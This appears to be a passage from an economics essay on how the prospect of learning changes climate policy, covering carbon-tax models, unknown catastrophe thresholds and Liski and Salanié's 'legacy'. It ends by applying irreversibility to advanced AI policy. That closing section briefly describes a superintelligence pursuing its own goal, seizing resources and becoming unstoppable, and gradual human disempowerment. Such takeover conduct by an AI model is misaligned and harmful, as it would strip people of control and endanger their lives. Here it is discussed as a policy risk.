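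They proved that the prospect of learning always lowers early cuts in this model, whatever form the learning takes. They then fitted the model to global warming. When a doubling of carbon costs an expected 0.3, 1.33 or 3.6 percent of world output, learning reduced the best cut in the first decade by 16, 19 and 20 percent, respectively. In the middle case, the cut fell from roughly 10 percent of emissions to roughly 8. As in the earlier quadratic example of global warming, learning lowers the early cut because people who can respond to bad news by cutting more later have less to fear from it.

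One likely reason learning mattered here and not in Webster's model is the damage function. In Karp and Zhang's model, each ton emitted makes the next one more harmful, a link between periods that Webster's model mostly lacked. Their result also limits what we can infer from Webster's account of regret. Webster associates beliefs skewed toward severe damage with stricter early policy. Karp and Zhang's policymakers hold such beliefs, but learning still favors laxer policy because the model's quadratic functions determine the direction of the effect.

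The model has no sunk equipment, so fear of wasting money on it doesn't explain the fall in early cuts. Emissions are nearly irreversible, since the stock decays by less than 1 percent a year, but Karp and Zhang found practically no chance that policymakers would want to emit less than zero. They also left out catastrophes, and thought that including them would weaken their result and might reverse it.

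Even so, raising expected damage from the middle case to the high one in Karp and Zhang's model increases the best cut in emissions by 138 percent, far more than learning reduces it. They say their results do not support ignoring the danger while people learn.

Other recursive models cover learning over a longer period. *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages are Unknown* (2020) estimates that learning about damages raises expected welfare by $750 billion. In Gerlagh and Liski's *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (2018), the carbon price would normally rise with income, but as people learn whether severe effects exist, it stops following income and responds to what they find. A policymaker who expects to learn therefore cannot announce the 2080 price today, but can say how it should depend on the evidence.

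### How fast can people learn about the climate?

New information is a reason to wait only if it arrives soon enough to be useful. In 1979, a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, so the range was the same as it had been more than three decades earlier. In 2021, the panel narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C.

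In a 1999 paper, Kelly and Kolstad studied a planner who learns about climate sensitivity from temperature records. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2014) cites their paper to support the view that even extreme data reveal little about the exact value of climate sensitivity.

The arithmetic of updating shows why. Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, in *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, write climate sensitivity as $1.2/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the strength of all the feedbacks that amplify warming. If $v_t$ is the variance of the planner's belief about $f$, another year of temperature data changes it according to

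$$\frac{1}{v_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{v_t}+\frac{(\zeta T_t)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $T_t$ is the warming so far, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each year's temperature, and $\zeta$ is a constant. The noise has two parts, measurement error and the natural variation of the weather. On their figures, measurement error accounts for only 36 percent of the variance. Perfect instruments would therefore make each year's data at most 56 percent more informative, and the rest of the noise would remain.

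Hwang and colleagues nevertheless find that the planner should spend far more on measuring temperatures than the world does now. This faster learning lowers the best carbon tax, and lowers it more when the risk is greater. Karp and Zhang also find that faster learning lowers the tax compared with slower learning, but the planner in Hwang and colleagues' model learns about the climate rather than about damage.

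The formula also implies that people learn faster in a hotter world. A year at 2°C of warming adds four times as much information as a year at 1°C. Strict climate policy therefore slows this kind of learning, a drawback that models with a fixed learning date leave out.

Van Wijnbergen and Willems argue that cutting emissions can speed up learning for a policymaker who doubts that people cause global warming at all. If emissions and temperatures both keep rising steadily, the data fit either a human or a natural cause. A sharp change in emissions would let the policymaker tell the two apart after about fifteen years of observation. A sharp increase would be as informative as a sharp cut, but nobody could take the extra gases back, so even the doubter should cut emissions. This is dependent learning, like the oil company's exploratory wells, except that the cautious choice produces the information.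 The argument assumes that people can simply go back to emitting if the cuts prove pointless, which ignores money sunk in clean equipment. It also addresses a question that the IPCC regards as settled, and has no bearing on how sensitive the climate is.

Policymakers may benefit from learning even if it doesn't give them a precise answer. At the start of Hwang and colleagues' model, $f$ has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which puts climate sensitivity between 2.5 and 5.5°C if $f$ is within one standard deviation of its mean. If the data eventually halved the standard deviation without changing the mean, that range would still be 2.9 to 4.2°C, but the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C would fall from about 12 percent to 1 percent. For someone who wants to cut emissions early mainly because of the worst case, that drop is most of what they need to know.

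However, temperature records provide little information about economic damage or the cost of cuts, which Nordhaus and Popp found to be the most valuable to know. In Karp and Zhang's model, policymakers learn about damage fairly quickly. If they initially expect a loss of 1.33 percent of output and the true loss is 3.6 percent, the stock of carbon is close to its ideal path within fifty years. This speed depends on the assumed noise, but learning still significantly affects early cuts when the noise is much greater. The effect disappears only when the noise is so great that policymakers learn almost nothing.

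### Late news and the cost of hurrying

Slow learning weakens the case for waiting. We can see this by giving the country in the small tree three decades, instead of two, to make its 12 units of cuts, and varying when the news arrives.

| When the news arrives | Cut in the first decade | Cost of one more unit in the third decade, if the climate is sensitive | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
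| At the start | 4 or 0 (average 2) | 8 | 24 |
| After one decade | 2.4 | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| After two decades | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Never | 4 | 8 | 48 |

The later the country learns the answer, the more it should cut at first. If it waits two decades, it has only one left to make up for what it didn't do, and cuts made in a hurry are expensive. The best hedge also depends on how steeply costs rise. If the cost of cuts rose with their cube instead of their square, the best hedge in the two-decade tree would be about 5 instead of 4, although the average of the best cuts under certainty would still be 3.

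*How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies* (Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte, 2024) studies this problem in a much fuller model. Its policymakers don't know the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a given target. Decarbonizing quickly costs extra in this model, whereas most climate-economy models assume that emissions fall as soon as governments spend money on cutting them. Past emissions are irreversible because they use up the budget, and the adjustment costs make it more expensive to catch up later.

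Bauer and colleagues find that delayed learning makes the policy more expensive, especially when there are adjustment costs, and moves investment toward the early years. Across industries, investment also starts high and declines, rather than rising to a peak first. This change is clearest in sectors where emissions are hard to cut, such as heavy industry. They attribute these results to the carbon price, which has to become very high if people learn late in the century that the budget is small. The third column of the table shows a mild version of the same effect.

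They compare early investment with a policy under certainty, not with a world in which nobody ever learns, so they measure the effect of uncertainty that lasts until a given date. In the table, too, a country that expects news after two decades cuts more at first than the average under certainty, but less than it would if no news were coming. Their results are strong evidence against waiting for late news, but they don't show that the prospect of learning itself favors early investment.

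Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, leave out learning. They join DICE to a climate model with 600 equally likely versions of the Earth system. They first find the best policy for each version separately, as if people knew the truth from the start, and then find the single policy that is best across all 600, as if people never learned it.

When the aim is to weigh costs against damages, the single policy brings net carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2041, about two decades earlier than the median of the separate policies. Its carbon price in 2030 is $425 a ton, higher than in more than 99 percent of the separate policies. If the aim is instead an even chance of staying below 2°C, uncertainty matters much less. The single policy reaches net zero three years sooner, and its 2030 price is 8 percent higher. For a 1.5°C limit, it reaches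 net zero 35 years sooner, and its price is 64 percent higher.

Irreversibility helps explain when uncertainty matters. Limiting the thaw of permafrost to 30 percent of its carbon, with 66 percent confidence, raises the 2030 price by 138 percent. Scientists are also very unsure about the speed of sea level rise, but limiting it raises the price only slightly because the speed can come back down. Past emissions are also partly reversible in this model, since people can remove carbon dioxide from the air. The single policy relies on this removal for a century or more to protect against bad outcomes.

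Gasser and colleagues ignore learning, arguing that past progress has been slow, that successful climate policy would keep the signal weak, and that any assumption about what people will learn and when is arbitrary. They add that learning would have to be very fast to change the carbon price in 2030 or the date of net zero. This last point is doubtful, because people who expect news can adjust before it arrives. In the three-decade example, news that comes only after twenty years still lowers the first cut by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and in Karp and Zhang's model, gradual learning lowers early cuts by up to a fifth. Some of the gap between Gasser and colleagues' two sets of policies exists only because nobody can ever revise the single one.

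They also expect the results with learning to lie between their two extremes. That is true in the examples here, but not in general. In Webster's version with induced innovation, learning sometimes made early policy stricter than it would have been without learning.

### The results compared

The table puts first the studies that compare policies with and without learning, or with faster and slower learning.

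| Study | Comparison | Effect on early cuts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (1994) | With and without learning | More | Close to zero |
| Webster, with induced innovation | With and without learning | More if expected damage is moderate, fewer if it is high | Noticeable even with a weaker innovation effect |
| Webster, standard model | With and without learning | Almost none | About 0.1% in the fitted version |
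| Kolstad (1996), with reversible equipment | With and without learning | Almost none | Negligible |
| Ulph and Ulph | With and without learning | Usually fewer | Small |
| Karp and Zhang | With and without learning | Fewer | 16–20% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Faster and slower learning | Fewer, through a lower carbon tax | Larger when the risk is greater |
| Manne and Richels (1992) | Certainty and later learning | Learning not isolated | – |
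| Hammitt and colleagues | Moderate and aggressive first-decade cuts, both with learning | Learning not isolated | – |
| Bauer and colleagues | Certainty and delayed learning | More early investment under delayed learning | Greater cost when adjustment is expensive |
| Gasser and colleagues | Certainty and no learning | More under uncertainty that never ends | 2030 carbon price 8% higher for 2°C, 64% higher for 1.5°C |
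| Nordhaus and Popp | Earlier and later knowledge | Value only | $1–2 billion for each year sooner |
| *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages are Unknown* | Learning about damages | Value only | $750 billion |

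## How do unknown catastrophe thresholds change the answer?

In most climate models so far, damage rises smoothly with emissions. Karp and Zhang thought that including catastrophes might reverse their finding that learning lowers early emissions cuts. For example, an ice sheet may start to melt irreversibly once warming passes a level that nobody knows in advance. How the catastrophe works determines what people can learn about such a threshold and whether they learn it in time to act, and economists have modeled this in conflicting ways.

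### Two older ways to model a catastrophe

In one kind of model, the catastrophe has some chance of striking each year, and this hazard depends only on the current stock of the pollutant. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year at today's stock. A society that keeps the stock there has a 37 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe for a century, and if it does, the hazard the next year is still 1 percent. The society learns nothing from surviving, because the model assumes that people already know how dangerous each stock is. The catastrophe will come eventually unless the hazard falls toward zero, so policy mostly delays it and limits the damage.

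In the other kind of model, the catastrophe strikes as soon as the stock passes a fixed but unknown threshold. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) traces this approach to Kemp's 1976 problem of eating a cake of unknown size and to Tsur and Zemel's work on natural catastrophes in the 1990s. Survival is very informative because it proves that every level the stock has reached so far is safe.

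For example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units.

| Highest stock reached safely | Where the threshold may still be | Chance that the next 10 units trigger the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 10% |
| 40 | 40 to 100 | 17% |
| 80 | 80 to 100 | 50% |

If a society survives, the threshold cannot lie in the lower part of the range, and the probability assigned to that part is spread evenly over the rest. This makes staying put safer but the next step more dangerous.

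Tsur and Zemel found that such a society should let a low stock rise to a certain level and then stop. If the stock is already above that level, the society should usually leave it where it is. Further emissions would risk the catastrophe, while reducing the stock would give up benefits without making anyone safer. The exception is a stock so high that the society would want to reduce it even if there were no threshold.

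The best policy at a high stock is different under the hazard model than under the threshold model, because in the hazard model a smaller stock is always safer. Liski and Salanié argue that the two models differ in their assumptions about the past. In effect, the catastrophe is already on its way in the hazard model, whereas in the threshold model it has certainly been avoided so far.

### When the catastrophe may already be under way

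Liski and Salanié allow for a delay between the trigger and the catastrophe. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back after the first crack but before the ice breaks. In their model, however, the planner doesn't observe the trigger and knows only that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

They call the probability that past increases have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet occurred, the "legacy" of the past. Let $F$ be the prior distribution of the threshold $S$, and $\bar Q$ the highest stock reached so far. Once triggered, the catastrophe occurs at a constant rate $\lambda$, so the average delay is $1/\lambda$. If the stock first passed the level $S$ at time $T(S)$, the legacy at time $t$ is

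$$L_t=\frac{A_t}{A_t+1-F(\bar Q)},\qquad A_t=\int_{S<\bar Q}e^{-\lambda(t-T(S))}\,dF(S)$$

Here $A_t$ is the probability that people have triggered the catastrophe but it hasn't yet occurred, and $1-F(\bar Q)$ is the probability that they haven't triggered it.

Suppose again that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the average delay is 20 years. If the stock has just jumped from 0 to 40, the legacy is 40 percent. Now suppose the stock stays at 40 for 20 years and no catastrophe occurs. A triggered catastrophe had a 37 percent chance of taking longer than that. The probability that a catastrophe was triggered but has not yet occurred is 0.4 × 0.37, or about 0.15, and the probability that none was triggered is 0.6. The legacy is now 0.15/0.75, or 20 percent.

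| How the stock reached 40 | Legacy now |
|---|---|
| Jumped there today | 40% |
| Rose steadily over the past 40 years | 22% |
| Jumped there 20 years ago | 20% |
| Jumped there 40 years ago | 8% |

The current stock is therefore not enough to judge the danger. A planner also needs to know how recently the stock rose.

### Two benchmark levels and two theorems

The best response to a given legacy depends on two benchmark levels of the stock. Let $b(Q)$ be the net benefit of permanently adding one more unit if there were no catastrophe, and let $D(Q)$ be the loss if the catastrophe occurs when the stock is $Q$. The chance that one more unit triggers it, if nothing has yet, is $h(Q)$. With a discount rate of $r$, the benchmarks satisfy

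$$b(Q_E)=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}\,h(Q_E)\,D(Q_E),\qquad b(Q_D)=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}\,D'(Q_D)$$

A planner sure nobody had triggered the catastrophe would stop adding to the stock at $Q_E$, because beyond it the risk of causing the catastrophe outweighs the benefit of another unit. A planner sure the catastrophe was coming would aim for $Q_D$, because another unit could no longer cause the catastrophe but would make it worse, by $D'$. The fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+r)$ allows for the delay before the loss. With an average delay of 20 years and a discount rate of 3 percent, the fraction is 0.625.

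The first theorem covers the case where $Q_E$ is below $Q_D$, which happens when a smaller stock would do little to soften the catastrophe. Starting from a low stock, the planner never reduces it and stops somewhere between the two benchmarks, where

$$b(Q)=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}\Big[(1-L)\,h(Q)\,D(Q)+L\,D'(Q)\Big]$$

Between the benchmarks, $hD$ is larger than $D'$. A higher legacy shifts weight from the larger cost to the smaller one, so the planner stops at a higher stock. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and restraint would barely reduce the damage, people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last.

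The second theorem covers the opposite case, where a smaller stock softens the catastrophe enough to put $Q_D$ below $Q_E$. If the legacy is high enough, the planner should cut the stock sharply at first. This cannot prevent a catastrophe already triggered, but it limits the damage. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy falls and the planner can let the stock rise again, until it settles at $Q_E$ or at its previous peak if that was higher. A higher legacy calls for deeper early cuts but does not change the final level. The theorem applies as long as the planner's long-run stock would not be certain to trigger the catastrophe.

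### A carbon budget of unknown size

Liski and Salanié use a "safe" carbon budget as one example, meaning the total that people can emit before triggering a catastrophe. The following numbers are invented. Emitting one unit is worth 20 to a country, and removing one costs 20. If the catastrophe occurs, the country loses 100 for each unit then in the stock. The threshold and the delay are as before, and the stock is 40.

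This country shouldn't emit any more. Even if it knew it hadn't triggered a catastrophe yet, the next unit would have about a 1 in 60 chance of triggering a loss of 4,000. After discounting for the delay, the expected loss is about 42, more than the benefit of 20.

Removing a unit from the stock and putting it back a year later costs 0.6, the interest on 20. If the catastrophe occurs during that year, the country avoids a loss of 100 but can no longer gain 20 by putting the unit back, so it is better off by 80. The chance of this is 5 percent of the legacy, $L$. The temporary cut is therefore worthwhile if $0.05 \times L \times 80 > 0.6$, which means a legacy above 15 percent.

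If the stock jumped to 40 today, the country should start cutting it at once. If the country can also remove and emit carbon quickly, it should keep the stock low for about 27 years, until the legacy has fallen to 15 percent, and then return to 40. If the stock rose steadily over 40 years, about 10 years of restraint are enough. If the jump to 40 happened forty years ago, the country should leave the stock at 40.

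Liski and Salanié's higher cutoff, which would be 32 percent with these numbers, applies to a cut that the country could never undo. Being able to reverse the cut makes it worthwhile at a much lower legacy, just as being able to resell abatement equipment in the earlier example favored buying it early.

Suppose instead that emitting a unit is worth 80. Even if the catastrophe were certain, one more unit would add only 62.5 to the expected loss, so the country would gain from emitting it. Its only reason to stop is the chance that it hasn't yet triggered the catastrophe, and a higher legacy weakens that reason. If the country stops, it stops at a stock of 57 if the legacy is 20 percent by then, and at 63 if the legacy is 60 percent. Liski and Salanié prove that if the initial legacy is above a critical value, the country should never stop, although this makes the catastrophe certain.

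### Lockdowns

In their pandemic illustration, the stock is the number of infected people, and the catastrophe is a breakdown of the health system or the economy. Social distancing lowers infections but reduces output. The first theorem applies if the breakdown would mainly reduce output, because having fewer people infected does little to limit that loss. The second applies if the breakdown would mainly cause deaths.

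Liski and Salanié simulate both cases. In the first, the planner would let infections rise to 300 if no catastrophe were possible, to 50 if sure nothing had been triggered, and to 110 if sure the breakdown was coming. These figures are in the model's units, not numbers of patients. Starting from 32, infections rise and level off between 50 and 110, at a higher level if the initial legacy is higher.

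In the second case, the planner starts late, with infections already at 230, and imposes a complete lockdown whenever the legacy is above zero. Infections then fall. The planner gradually relaxes the lockdown as fears of a breakdown fade, and infections eventually return to 230. The lockdown lasts longer when the initial legacy is higher. The pattern resembles the "hammer and dance" policies of the Covid-19 pandemic, in which governments first suppressed infections and then eased restrictions.

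Liski and Salanié also suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was more lenient than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus could not be contained, which they interpret as belief in a high legacy, while its neighbors seemed to believe in a low one. But this explanation does not fit either theorem well. In the first, a planner with a low legacy stops the rise in infections earlier but doesn't reduce them. In the second, strict early lockdowns go with a high legacy. The three countries may instead have disagreed about how much a lower infection level would soften a breakdown. The same problem affects Liski and Salanié's suggestion that countries with a low-legacy view of the climate would make the strictest early cuts in emissions.

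### Decision-makers who cannot see the past

The legacy depends on the whole history of the stock, which later decision-makers may not know. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) studies a series of decision-makers with the same aims who can see the current stock but not their predecessors' actions. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, the yearly chance of a catastrophe jumps permanently. The catastrophe ends all benefits, and nobody can reduce its damage, so a decision-maker who thinks the stock has already passed the tipping point has little reason to hold back.

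Guillouet and Martimort find that these decision-makers act too cautiously. If successors could see past emissions, someone who emitted more today would expect them to conclude that the tipping point was more likely behind them, and to hold back less. When they can't see what she did, she loses this reason to emit more. Low emissions then keep everyone optimistic that the tipping point is still ahead, which seems to justify further caution. Their simulations suggest, however, that the mistake does little harm, because the cautious path differs from the best one mainly in the early years.

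In a revised version of the paper, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) show how a period without a catastrophe can make a planner more careful. In one example, there is a 90 percent chance that the tipping point has already been passed at the start, and otherwise it lies 10 units ahead. The planner begins with an action of 1.85, close to the 2 that someone with no concern for the future would choose. A planner who knew that the tipping point was ahead would begin at 0.59. After about five periods without a catastrophe, there is only about a 6 percent chance that the tipping point has been passed, and the uncertain planner now acts more cautiously than the one who knew.

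Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*, consider officials who see the current stock but have biased beliefs. A cap on early actions can improve welfare because a constitution cannot specify the right action for every situation.

### How much thresholds raise the carbon tax

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, put an unknown temperature threshold into Nordhaus's DICE model. An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), describes the set-up in detail. Crossing the threshold either raises climate sensitivity from 3°C to as much as 6°C or slows the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by up to 75 percent. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C, so warming further without crossing it rules out the lower part of this range, as in the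 table above. Besides its usual damage, an extra ton of emissions in this model raises the chance of crossing the threshold and does more harm if the world has crossed it.

Without a threshold, the best carbon tax in 2015 was about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. The most severe threshold raised it to $13.50 or $14, depending on its type. The percentage increase was larger later in the century, so peak warming fell from 3.3°C to as little as 2.8°C.

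Cai objects that the model makes people safe as soon as temperatures stop rising, even at 4°C. Liski and Salanié relax this assumption, which corresponds to the case where the catastrophe strikes at once and the legacy is always zero. Cai also objects that the model makes tipping certain by 4.27°C, which no climate study supports. This matters less than it seems, because warming in the model peaks at 3.3°C even without a threshold, so the assumption still leaves about a 27 percent chance that people would never reach the threshold.

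Cai also co-wrote the main rival model, which appears in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek 2015), a preprint of an article that Cai and Lontzek published in 2019. In this model, the yearly chance of tipping depends on the current temperature and is based on surveys of experts. The damage then unfolds in stages, and both the length of the stages and the final damage are uncertain. The social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more ton and equals the best tax, was $125 per ton of carbon in 2005 with both economic and climate risks, compared with $35 in DICE. Other plausible assumptions about tipping raised it to $354. Per ton of carbon dioxide, the unit Lemoine and Traeger use, these figures are about $34, $10 and $97.

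In this model, people learn nothing about the hazard by surviving, but they know at once when tipping has begun. Cai reports that the social cost of carbon then drops sharply because emissions cuts can no longer prevent or delay the event, even though most of the damage is still to come. If the trigger were hidden, a planner could not tell when tipping had begun and would have to adjust the tax gradually as the legacy changed.

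Later estimates vary widely. *Policy makers should not discount the damages from future climate tipping points* (2015), a news summary, reports that an uncertain future tipping point raises the cost of carbon emitted now by 50 to 200 percent. In *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) found that including three tipping points that can trigger one another nearly doubled today's optimal carbon tax. According to Cai, a 2016 model with five interacting tipping points raised the present social cost of carbon nearly eightfold, while Nordhaus found in 2019 that the loss of the Greenland ice sheet alone added little. When tipping points interact, passing one can raise the social cost of carbon instead of lowering it, because there are still others to avoid.

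These figures compare a world with tipping points to one without them, so they measure the effect of the danger, not the effect of learning about it. Wiskich (2019), in *The Optimal Carbon Tax with a Tipping Climate and Peak Temperature*, considers planners who update their beliefs about the threshold and planners who do not. His model assumes that tipping happens as soon as the temperature passes the threshold, and learning that tipping has not occurred lowers the tax in this model.

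### Waiting for a warning that comes late

In the model where crossing the threshold triggers the catastrophe immediately, a country that waits for clear evidence of danger gets it only when the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe instead follows after a delay, its absence so far is weak evidence of safety, especially if the stock has risen recently.

When the stock has just jumped to 40, the legacy is 40 percent. If the country holds the stock there for 20 years and nothing happens, the legacy falls to 20 percent. If it instead adds 2 units a year over the same 20 quiet years, the stock reaches 80 and the legacy rises to 67 percent, because the country keeps moving into levels it hasn't had time to test. Waiting is therefore informative mainly if the country stops adding to the stock.

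Cai concludes that "wait and see" makes no sense as a climate policy, because emissions have lasting effects and changes in the climate may be irreversible. Lemoine and Traeger's 2016 results support acting early, since including tipping points in their model raised the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 percent. But a hidden trigger doesn't always favor restraint. In a simple climate model, Liski and Salanié find that either theorem can apply, depending on the parameter values. To choose between them, a planner needs to know how much a smaller stock of greenhouse gases would soften a catastrophe already under way.

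## What is irreversible on each side of the choice about advanced AI?

A government deciding how fast companies may develop advanced AI faces much the same problem as one deciding how fast to cut emissions, since either choice can cause permanent losses. "Advanced AI" here means systems that match skilled professionals at nearly all mental work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and systems that far exceed them (superintelligence). To apply the rule from the abatement example, $pD>(1-p)sc$, we need to know which losses on each side are permanent.

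### Permanent losses from going ahead

Human extinction is the most obvious irreversible outcome of building advanced AI. People who fear it think that a superintelligence might pursue some goal of its own, take the resources that people need to live, and be too capable for anyone to stop.

People could also survive but lose control for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites work on "gradual disempowerment", in which people gradually lose influence over several parts of society as AI takes over more of what they do. The loss would be permanent if people no longer had the power to reverse it.

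Releasing an AI system or a dangerous capability is only sometimes irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted concern. So suspending the models could not withdraw knowledge of the vulnerability. Nobody can withdraw a model either once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

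Experts disagree widely about the odds of an irreversible AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2 percent if it progresses slowly. The institute's figures probably overstate the risk of extinction, because humanity might recover from such a catastrophe, but they leave out any loss of control that kills few people.

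*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or another lasting catastrophe. They range from less than 0.01 percent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25 percent. These estimates are rough, and some people mean extinction while others mean any lasting catastrophe. Reports of the same person's estimate can also differ. The list gives 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50 percent.

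In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the case for AI catastrophe was abstract and based little on how real systems behaved, and that GPT-4 already understood human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. But GPT-4 mostly answered questions, so its behavior is weak evidence about systems that act on their own for long periods.

### What people lose by waiting

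Deaths are the clearest permanent loss from delay. In 2025, 63 million people died, or about 173,000 a day, according to the updated figures in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023). The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a figure of 170,000 a day from all causes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

A day's delay adds that many deaths only if AI would have prevented all of them. Suppose it would eventually prevent a share $f$ of them. If nothing else changes, a year's delay then adds $f\times 63$ million deaths in total, however slowly the new treatments spread, because the whole decline in deaths comes a year later. If $f$ is 2 percent, that is about 3,500 deaths for each day of delay, and if $f$ is one half, about 86,000.

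Estimates of what AI could prevent differ widely. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Bostrom assumes that people could keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

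The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expect much less. Their median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 500,000 if AI progresses rapidly and 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. The difference is about 3,200 deaths a day, or just under 2 percent of today's deaths from all causes, though it covers only three diseases. Many doubted that new drugs would help much soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates from these diseases high. They forecast a US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

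The benefits may also be a long way off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. Even Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, allowed several more years for experiments and clinical trials. Most people who die this year would therefore die under any AI policy. Those who would die because of a delay are the people who die shortly before the treatments reach them.

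Growth is easier to recover. Advanced economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades, and the same experts expect 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Suppose AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent permanently, and a government delays this by ten years. Incomes at every later date are then about 25 percent lower than without the delay, but people still reach each level of income about six years later. The loss is permanent for anyone who dies in the meantime. The loss in well-being may also be smaller than the loss in income, since the forecasters expected average life satisfaction to stay almost flat however fast AI advances.

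Bostrom argues that well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, so a delay also leaves people exposed to these dangers for longer. This exposure does permanent harm only if one of the disasters happens. The experts' forecasts give little sign that AI would reduce these other dangers. If AI progresses rapidly, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, of which AI accounts for 10 points. If it progresses slowly, they put the chance of one from AI at 2 percent, roughly 30 percent of the total. Both cases leave about 5 percent for all other causes, though medians don't add up exactly.

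### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers a much larger loss from delay. Stars are irreversibly burning energy that a spacefaring civilization could use to support worthwhile lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to hold $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support $10^{10}$ people, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ people at once, and a century's delay in settling it would lose about that many potential lives. A century has about $3\times10^9$ seconds, so each second of delay would lose about 30 trillion potential lives, which Bostrom reports as "over ten trillion".

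Bostrom gets a larger number by supposing that people could live as simulated minds on computers. One star could power $10^{42}$ operations a second, enough for $10^{25}$ minds if each needs $10^{17}$. The supercluster could then support $10^{38}$ lives a century, or about $3\times10^{28}$ a second, which he rounds up to $10^{29}$.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources would remain usable for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1 percent of them. Raising the chance of ever using them by one percentage point gains at least as much. Cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years, which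 is far longer than any AI policy under discussion would cause.

Barnett objects that this argument works only if value rises in proportion to resources, nothing is lost if new people replace everyone now alive, a long delay does not change how good the eventual civilization is, and people do not discount the future. Bostrom had already addressed part of this objection. He thinks the conclusion holds even with some discounting, and under many views besides utilitarianism, as long as they add up the welfare of different people.

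The discount rate matters a great deal, however. At 1 percent a year, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of only about one year, if success is otherwise nearly certain. But the same rate makes a death 500 years from now count less than a hundredth as much as a death today, which is hard to defend if the only difference is the date.

### If only existing people count

The ranking changes for someone who cares only about people who already exist. For them, extinction is bad only because it cuts short the lives of people now living. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody alive could expect to benefit from settling space, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each person. That would be an immense disaster, but comparable to poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would no longer be the top priority.

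People alive today who might live long enough to benefit from advanced AI have more to lose from both extinction and delay. A utilitarian who counts everyone would always choose more safety over more speed. Someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom takes this second approach in his 2026 paper, and his timing models often favor an early launch even at a high risk of catastrophe.

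One argument for counting only existing people is that never being born deprives nobody of anything, whereas a person dying of cancer loses a great deal if a cure comes too late. Barnett adds that if people were fully replaceable, it would not be bad if everyone alive died painlessly and an equally happy population took their place, a conclusion few people would accept.

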